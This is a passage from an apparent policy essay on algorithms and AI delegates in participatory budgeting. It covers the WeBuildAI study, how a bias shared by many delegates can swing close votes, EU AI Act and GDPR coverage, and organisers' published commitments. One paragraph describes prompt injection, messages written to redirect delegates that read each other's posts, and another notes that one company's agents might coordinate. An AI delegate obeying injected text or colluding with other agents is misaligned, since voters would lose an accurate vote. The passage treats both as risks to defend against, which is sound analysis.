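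Ford's ideas on automated tools are more useful for organisers. Voters already use websites that compare their opinions with the parties' positions, and in a 2012 survey 20 to 40 percent of the electorate in several European countries had used one. Nobody can forbid such tools without intruding on people's privacy, so Ford would let approved tools run inside the voting system, provided that anyone can inspect their code and the system automatically publishes how many voters use each one. Experts can then concentrate on the tools that affect the most votes.

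People can learn little about how a language model will vote from its public code, so the usage figures matter more. The voting system can produce them just by recording which tool filled in each ballot and publishing the totals.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) is an older example of models that vote on people's behalf. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food from shops with organisations that can use it. Staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors built 23 models of how to choose who receives a donation. Participants first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get the food, and a program learned each person's priorities from the answers. Most then also wrote their own scoring rules, for example giving extra points for poverty.

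For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the program added up the points each recipient earned from its places in the rankings. A staff member saw the top twelve and made the final choice. In a simulation with 1,760 past donations, the models spread the food much more evenly than the staff had, with a Gini coefficient of 0.42 instead of 0.68. The typical trip was also shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

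The participants had more control over their delegates than Habermolt's users do. Fifteen of them compared the learned model with their own rules, saw where the two disagreed, and chose one. On 50 new questions, the learned models matched their owners' answers about 83 percent of the time on average, and the written rules 78 percent. But one volunteer's learned model matched only 56 percent of her answers, compared with 80 percent for her rules. Another participant chose his rules even though the learned model was more accurate, because he thought a policy should follow principles. Participants can't make that choice if an organiser simply installs the most accurate model.

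The method also affected people's views. One staff member gave priority to travel time when she compared pairs of organisations, but to poverty and income when she wrote rules. Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 questions so the program could update their models. Eight others had dropped out early because their jobs or schedules changed, but their first models were still among the 23 used for voting.

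The models also had unequal votes. Participants thought the charity's staff knew the whole operation best and on average gave them 46 percent of the voting power. Three staff members shared this, so each of their models counted for nearly five times as much as a volunteer's. The people who eat the food had no models, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

### Representing absent people through one model

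The argument for delegates is that they could represent people who don't take part. In Winterthur, most invited residents did not join the 2024 committee, and some of them were probably working evenings or caring for children. Low and Duys see delegates as a way to include people in decisions where gathering them would cost too much, not as a replacement for those who already take part. Even an imperfect delegate may be better than leaving these people out entirely.

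Low and Duys also acknowledge the strongest objections. Predicting what someone would want is not the same as having her permission to act for her. People who send an agent in their place lose the chance to sharpen their views by arguing with others, which is much of the point of deliberation. If they never correct their agents, the agents come to reflect the company that made the model.

Many AI delegates from one provider are a special risk because a small bias they share can reverse a close vote. In a yes-or-no vote among 1,000 residents, 490 want yes and 510 want no. Four hundred of them use delegates from the same provider, whose model leans towards yes, so the share of yes votes among these 400 is five percentage points higher than if they had voted themselves. That moves 20 votes from no to yes, and yes wins 510 to 490 although most residents wanted no.

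Independent mistakes would do less harm. If each of the 400 delegates had a 5 percent chance of voting wrongly and their owners were evenly split, the errors would mostly cancel out, typically changing the number of yes votes by four or five and rarely by more than nine. If the owners lean one way, the errors tend to shrink the majority. With 240 owners in favour and 160 against, delegates that are wrong 23 percent of the time would turn about 55 yes votes into no and 37 no votes into yes, so the majority would lose about 18 votes.

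Usage figures let anyone work out how fragile a result is. The smallest shared bias that could have decided it is

bias = margin / (2 × number of delegates)

because each vote that changes sides changes the margin by two. For the result of 510 to 490 this gives 20/800, or 2.5 points, which is well within what a model might do. For 600 to 400 it gives 25 points, and nobody needs to worry about a small lean.

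Measuring the bias itself is much harder. The organiser can ask some delegate users to vote themselves and compare their votes with the delegates' votes. But if delegates are wrong 23 percent of the time, reliably detecting a five-point bias takes about 700 comparisons, and the 400 delegate users can provide only 400 on a single question. The organiser would have to ask the same people about several questions and assume that the model leans the same way on all of them.

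Limiting each provider to 100 voters would reduce the shift from one company's bias to 5 votes. The limit would help less if different providers' models lean the same way, which is possible. On Habermolt, opinions written by agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were as similar to each other as those written by the site's own agents. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that models of mixed groups of people and machines typically assume the agents are independent, although agents that belong to one company might coordinate.

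In a budget vote, counting by the method of equal shares also limits the damage that delegates with a shared preference can do, because 400 of them among 1,000 voters control only 40 percent of the virtual money.

Delegates that read each other's messages are also at risk of prompt injection, in which someone writes a text designed to change how a model behaves. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis studies this problem too. In a discussion like those on Habermolt, one such message could reach hundreds of delegates. A delegate that only fills in a ballot from the official project descriptions is much less exposed, so an organiser who needs only votes has no reason to let delegates exchange messages.

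For a participatory budget, most of these problems are smaller if the delegate drafts a ballot and the person confirms it:

- The resident gives permission for one vote or one topic, and it expires when that vote ends.
- The delegate asks a few questions about the actual projects each time, because last year's answers may be out of date.
- She receives the draft a week before the deadline, with a reason for each choice, and can change any line.
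- Only a ballot that she confirms counts. If she also votes herself, her own ballot replaces the draft.
- If she withdraws, the provider deletes its notes on her, and any draft she has not confirmed disappears.

This leaves out people who never answer, and some supporters of delegates would say these people need one most. The organiser could count the unconfirmed drafts separately and publish the result next to the official one. If the two differ a lot, the city learns something about who didn't vote, without spending anyone's share of the budget on a guess about what they want.

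### Adjustable settings and power

A provider might answer these worries by letting users adjust more settings, such as how cautious the delegate is or how much weight it gives to cost. König (2022) argues in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm‑based services* that such settings do not remove the imbalance between users and providers. König writes mainly about systems that choose news and other online content, but the argument also applies to delegates.

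To use a setting well, a person has to know how it changes the result and express what she wants in the terms the system offers. Doing so reveals more about her to a company that already knows more than she does. If she keeps the default, she still accepts somebody's choice of trade-offs. König also cites research in which controls that did nothing may have made users more satisfied, so user satisfaction is not evidence that a setting works.

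König sees some value in settings, since working out one's priorities can lead to more considered views. This seems to have happened in WeBuildAI, where writing rules helped several participants notice their own inconsistencies. But they had hours of help from researchers, while most residents with a delegate would have only a settings page.

Differences between people's AI agents can also add to inequality. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish between having an agent at all, how good it is, and how many a person can use. In a vote, the organiser can prevent people from gaining an advantage through extra agents by accepting one ballot per registered person. Differences in quality are harder to address, especially where agents argue or bargain with each other. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that people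 with weaker agents predictably lose out in negotiations, and discusses proposals for a basic service that everyone could use.

A city could give every resident the same free delegate. This would remove the advantage of paying for a better one, but it would also increase the damage from a shared bias. If all 1,000 residents in the example used the city's delegate, the five-point lean would move 50 votes instead of 20. A city that wants both equal access and independent errors would have to pay for several delegates from different providers, assign them at random to residents who don't choose one, and publish how each provider's delegates voted. Random assignment would also make a bias easier to spot. The residents assigned to each provider would be similar on average, so a large difference in how their delegates voted would probably come from the models.

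## Setting the rules in advance: the law and the organiser's commitments

People with an AI delegate can change only the settings its provider offers, and committee members depend on their organiser in much the same way. Before the 2024 committee met, the Winterthur organisers had chosen the rule, the grouping and the slider's default. They had also decided when members could set the algorithm's share. Members did so after casting their online votes, so while voting they could not know whether those votes would allocate the whole budget or none of it.

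### Why the settings can matter more than the slider

Terzopoulou, Keijzer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Rule–Tool–User Nexus in Digital Collective Decisions* that a voting rule, the software that runs it and the people who use it all affect one another. Earlier studies they cite found that hints, information about other users and the order of questions can influence people in ways the designers did not intend. One hint they mention, shown to voters who have approved only one option, is that it often makes sense to approve every option they consider better than average.

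This hint can change which projects win even if nobody changes her mind about any of them. Suppose the ballot in the ten-voter example shows it, and voters 7 to 10, who had supported only C, add B because they like it a little. B now has nine supporters, more than any other project, so equal shares funds it first, at 4.44 each. The nine supporters have 5.56 left each, which is too little for A or C, so the rule funds D instead. The winners change from A and C to B and D. If the organisers then top up the virtual accounts in the usual way, C wins again but A does not.

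The slider stays at 100 percent throughout. Switching to the greedy rule, or to another version of equal shares, would also change the winners without anyone moving the slider. The slider matters too, but members can see it on a screen and discuss it, while few will ask about a hint or a version number.

The organiser also controls how useful an offer is by choosing when to make it. The 2025 committee could still change its result, but only at the end of a long day, when few people want to reopen a decision.

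All of this can happen without bad intentions, because somebody has to choose the software before anyone can vote with it. The question is whether the law makes the organiser disclose or share these choices.

### Whether the AI Act covers a counting rule

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. The central condition is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that follows fixed rules written by people and does not learn, reason or build a model at any stage.

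Equal shares almost certainly belongs in that excluded group, since people wrote down every step. Some doubt remains because the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, and equal shares searches for the lowest price in every round. But the Commission seems to have in mind programs that draw conclusions from encoded expert knowledge, such as early systems for medical diagnosis. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

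The program that formed the Winterthur discussion groups is harder to classify. The Commission lists clustering and dimensionality reduction as machine learning techniques, and the members' map was made with principal component analysis, a form of dimensionality reduction. The Commission excludes purely descriptive software, and an organiser could argue that the program only described the votes. Even so, this program, which members had no say over, would be more likely to count as AI than the tool with the slider.

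The Act's definition depends on how software works, not on how much it decides. It therefore covers a language-model chatbot that gives the town hall's opening hours, but not a rule that allocates CHF 380,000. The Act would not normally apply in Winterthur anyway, because Switzerland is not in the EU.

Under 2025 amendments to the EU directive on settling consumer disputes out of court, the parties must be told if the body handling their dispute uses automated means to decide, and they may ask for a human review. As the Commission points out in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, these safeguards also cover technology that is not AI. A similar clause for participatory budgets would cover the method of equal shares, but this directive applies only to consumer disputes.

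### Elections, referendums and participatory votes

Among the systems it permits, the Act imposes its strictest duties on those it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts only if it is meant to influence the vote and people encounter its output directly. Elections and referendums at every level qualify, including local ones.

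The Commission gives no example from participatory budgeting. A residents' vote on a list of projects is usually neither an election nor a referendum in the legal sense, so most of these processes probably fall outside the entry. The entry could apply if a city puts its project list to a formal local referendum. The table applies the draft to both situations. The rows on ballot counting and chatbots in a formal referendum follow the Commission's examples, and the other rows are interpretation that no court has tested.

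| Tool | Formal local referendum | Ordinary participatory budget |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner that reads and counts ballots | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Chatbot that explains when and how to vote | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Chatbot that recommends choices from a voter's views | High-risk | Probably not |
| AI summary of residents' comments | Not high-risk, unless the organiser means it to steer voters | Not high-risk |
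| AI delegate that drafts a ballot for the voter to confirm | Probably high-risk | Probably not |
| AI delegate that votes without showing her anything | Unclear | Probably not |

The third row rests on the Commission's treatment of voter advice applications, which ask people about their views and name the closest party. A delegate that drafts a ballot does much the same. A delegate that votes without showing its user the ballot might escape this treatment, because the user never encounters its output. It would then face lighter duties even though it gives the user less control. However, election law would probably forbid such a delegate in a formal referendum.

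In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the Commission's examples but asks for a clearer rule on general-purpose chatbots. A chatbot with no safeguard against giving voting advice can apparently count as a voter advice tool, and it is unclear which safeguards are enough. This may still change, as the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. An organiser can avoid this uncertainty by restricting the chatbot to facts about the procedure and the projects.

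### Notice now, human oversight later

Some duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, providers (the companies that develop AI systems) have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with one, according to the European Commission. Organisations that use AI must also disclose when a publication on a matter of public interest is AI-generated, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. This probably covers a summary of residents' comments on a city's website. However, the duty does not apply if a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a city that does both can lawfully publish an AI summary without a label.

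The duties for systems on the high-risk list, including human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved them to 2 December 2027. A system already in use on that date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that installs a high-risk voting adviser in 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years without having to meet these duties.

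Once they apply, Article 14 requires providers to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and monitor it. According to the list reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must give overseers training, authority and support.

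This resembles the override power a committee needs, but the organisation appoints the overseer, so a member of staff can satisfy Article 14 while citizens have no way to object. The Commission also makes clear that adding a human check does not take a system off the high-risk list, so an organisation cannot avoid the high-risk rules that way.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* notes that the Act puts most of the burden on providers, although people's habit of following a machine also depends on design and context. A provider can add a stop button, but in a citizens' process the organiser controls the context, including how long members have to review a list and whether they write down their own views first.

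### Data protection and the Council of Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, which cover contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, come with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, for example, people can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

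A resident who wanted the playground can't use Article 22 when equal shares funds the bicycle path, because the decision is about projects and does not single her out. The article protects individuals from decisions about themselves, so it doesn't give a group any right over a collective result.

An artist who applies in her own name is better placed, because losing a CHF 30,000 grant may affect her income. She would still have to show that the decision was solely automated, although the count only adds up human voters' opinions of her project. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it. So if a committee approves the list without examining it, that might not be enough human involvement. It is unclear how a court would treat a score made of people's votes.

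The GDPR matters more for the data that goes into the process. Ballots and a delegate's notes can reveal political opinions, which the law protects especially strictly. An organiser will often need explicit consent to let a delegate use them, and a resident can withdraw that consent at any time. Of the four powers over an algorithm, European law therefore best protects the individual's power to stay out, as long as the tool uses personal data and relies on consent. Swiss law also requires notice of automated individual decisions and human review on request, but like the GDPR, this rule protects individuals.

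The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in 2024. States that join it must protect their democratic processes, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Where the context calls for it, they must also ensure that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system. Each state decides how to apply these duties to private bodies such as foundations. The convention defines AI much as the EU does, so it doesn't cover a fixed counting rule either.

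### What published commitments offer

Guidance for organisers goes further than the law on some points. In *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), a summary of its study with the OECD, the Bertelsmann Stiftung recommends that governments set clear limits, build up their own capacity and involve citizens in designing and overseeing AI systems. It also warns against dependence on closed software. Decidim, the free participation software first developed in Barcelona, has a social contract for organisations that use it, which covers open code, traceable contributions and data protection. The contract predates the wide use of language models.

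| | Notice | Choice of extent | Override | Route without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Chatbots and some published text | None | Appointed staff, for high-risk systems only | None |
| GDPR | How an organisation uses personal data | None | Human review of some decisions about one person | Refusing or withdrawing consent |
| Council of Europe convention | Through national law | None | Remedies through national law | None |
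| OECD and Bertelsmann Stiftung | Transparency | Indirect, through a role in design | Human oversight and a way to contest outcomes | Warning about digital exclusion |
| Decidim's social contract | Open code, traceable contributions | None | None for algorithms | Equal access as a principle |
| Winterthur in 2024 | Winners visible at each slider position | Slider, from zero to the whole budget | Vetoes and smaller grants | None |

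Only the Winterthur committee could directly choose how much the algorithm decided, so the column on extent is nearly empty. The organisers gave the committee that choice and could withdraw it next year. Involving citizens in design is promising, but an organiser can meet that commitment with a single workshop on minor details such as button colours. The process's own rules determine how much control citizens have over an algorithm, except in special cases such as parliamentary elections in Germany, where the 2009 ruling on voting machines applies.

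### A commitment that fits on one page

An organiser can therefore publish those rules before sending invitations. The draft below would suit a committee of about 40 people. The right-hand column gives the failure that each promise addresses and need not be published.

| We promise that | Because |
|---|---|
| The invitation names every algorithm and AI tool, its job, one benefit and one drawback. | British respondents who read only about benefits trusted the government more, and a paragraph on one drawback reversed this. |
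| Before voting opens, we publish the rule, its exact version, the ballot and the plan for leftover money. | Two versions of equal shares pick different winners from the same ten ballots. |
| Members set the algorithm's share in private before they vote. They type any number from zero to 100 in an empty box. | The 2024 committee kept the 50:50 that its organisers had set. |
| We announce beforehand how the answers become one number, for example by the median. | An average rewards members who exaggerate. |
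| Each member sees her own receipt, and three members chosen by the committee rerun the count. | Receipts can add up for a result that the rule did not produce. |
| Members note their concerns alone before reviewing the list, and we plant mistakes in a practice round. | Professionals followed biased AI advice as often as fair advice. |
| Money from a vetoed project goes back to the members who paid for it. | A majority can veto a minority's project to pay for its own. |
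| Anyone can decline an AI tool beforehand, in writing. A person then does the same job by the same deadline. | A refuser's comment can end up in an appendix, and asking at the table exposes her. |
| No AI system casts a vote that the voter has not confirmed. | Only 8 of 91 Habermolt users ever revised an opinion that their agent had written. |
| A named person chose these tools and answers for that choice. | Detroit's police chief blamed the detectives when facial recognition failed. |
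| The next committee can set the share to zero, and we keep instructions for deciding by hand. | People fear that institutions will come to depend on a system they can't switch off. |

The named person could also publish a short justification for each tool, as Green wants agencies to do for high-stakes algorithms. A city with thousands of voters would need independent checkers instead of the three members.

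Such a page gives members little to enforce in court, and an organiser can break it. It helps to print the page in the call for projects, so that applicants can refer to it, and to name someone outside the organisation to hear complaints. The organiser should also set a rule for changing the page. For example, members could amend it by a recorded vote that takes effect in the next round, so that a majority that dislikes the first results cannot change the veto rule for the current round.

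### The cost of choosing

Every choice about procedure takes time from choosing projects. If a committee spent ten minutes on each of seven settings, it would use 70 minutes, a sixth of a seven-hour meeting like Winterthur's. Across 38 members that adds up to 44 hours, and many of them came to talk about theatre and music. People who like rules or speak confidently would probably shape the outcome most. Others might agree to anything to move on.

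Experience with privacy choices supports this worry. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how constant requests to accept cookies, the small files that track people online, wear users down until they stop paying attention. Tools that refuse tracking automatically require know-how, and the people who use them probably differ from those who don't, which skews whose data companies collect. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but research the paper reviews finds that most cookie notices leave people neither informed nor in control. The same could happen to a committee that clicks through seven settings.

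So the organiser should ask members to decide only a few things. In the draft above, the whole committee sets only the algorithm's share and chooses three checkers. Members can give their preferred share at home after reading one page, and because they answer in private, confident members have no more say than anyone else. The organiser sets and publishes the rest, so a member with a strong objection can at least raise it before the vote.

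A small group drawn by lot could decide technical settings, such as the version of equal shares. Kyi and colleagues propose a similar method for data collection, replacing individual consent with consent assemblies, in which a randomly selected group hears from different sides and decides for everybody. An organiser could draw five members, give them an evening with the designers and let them pick the version and the wording of the ballot. Five people can be unrepresentative or easy for the designers to persuade, so they should publish their reasons, and the full committee should be able to send the choice back once.

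Agreeing on settings may also take less time than organisers fear. In an experiment that Kyi and colleagues cite, people negotiating over privacy preferences agreed in 97.5 percent of scenarios, taking just over three minutes on average. A committee's decision about a budget rule is probably much more complex, so an organiser should time the discussion in a practice round before relying on that figure.

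The amount of procedure should also depend on the stakes. For a neighbourhood fund of CHF 5,000, a page of commitments and an evening spent discussing the rules would be excessive. The organiser can use the greedy rule with a show of hands, announce it in one sentence on the invitation, and spend the evening on the projects.
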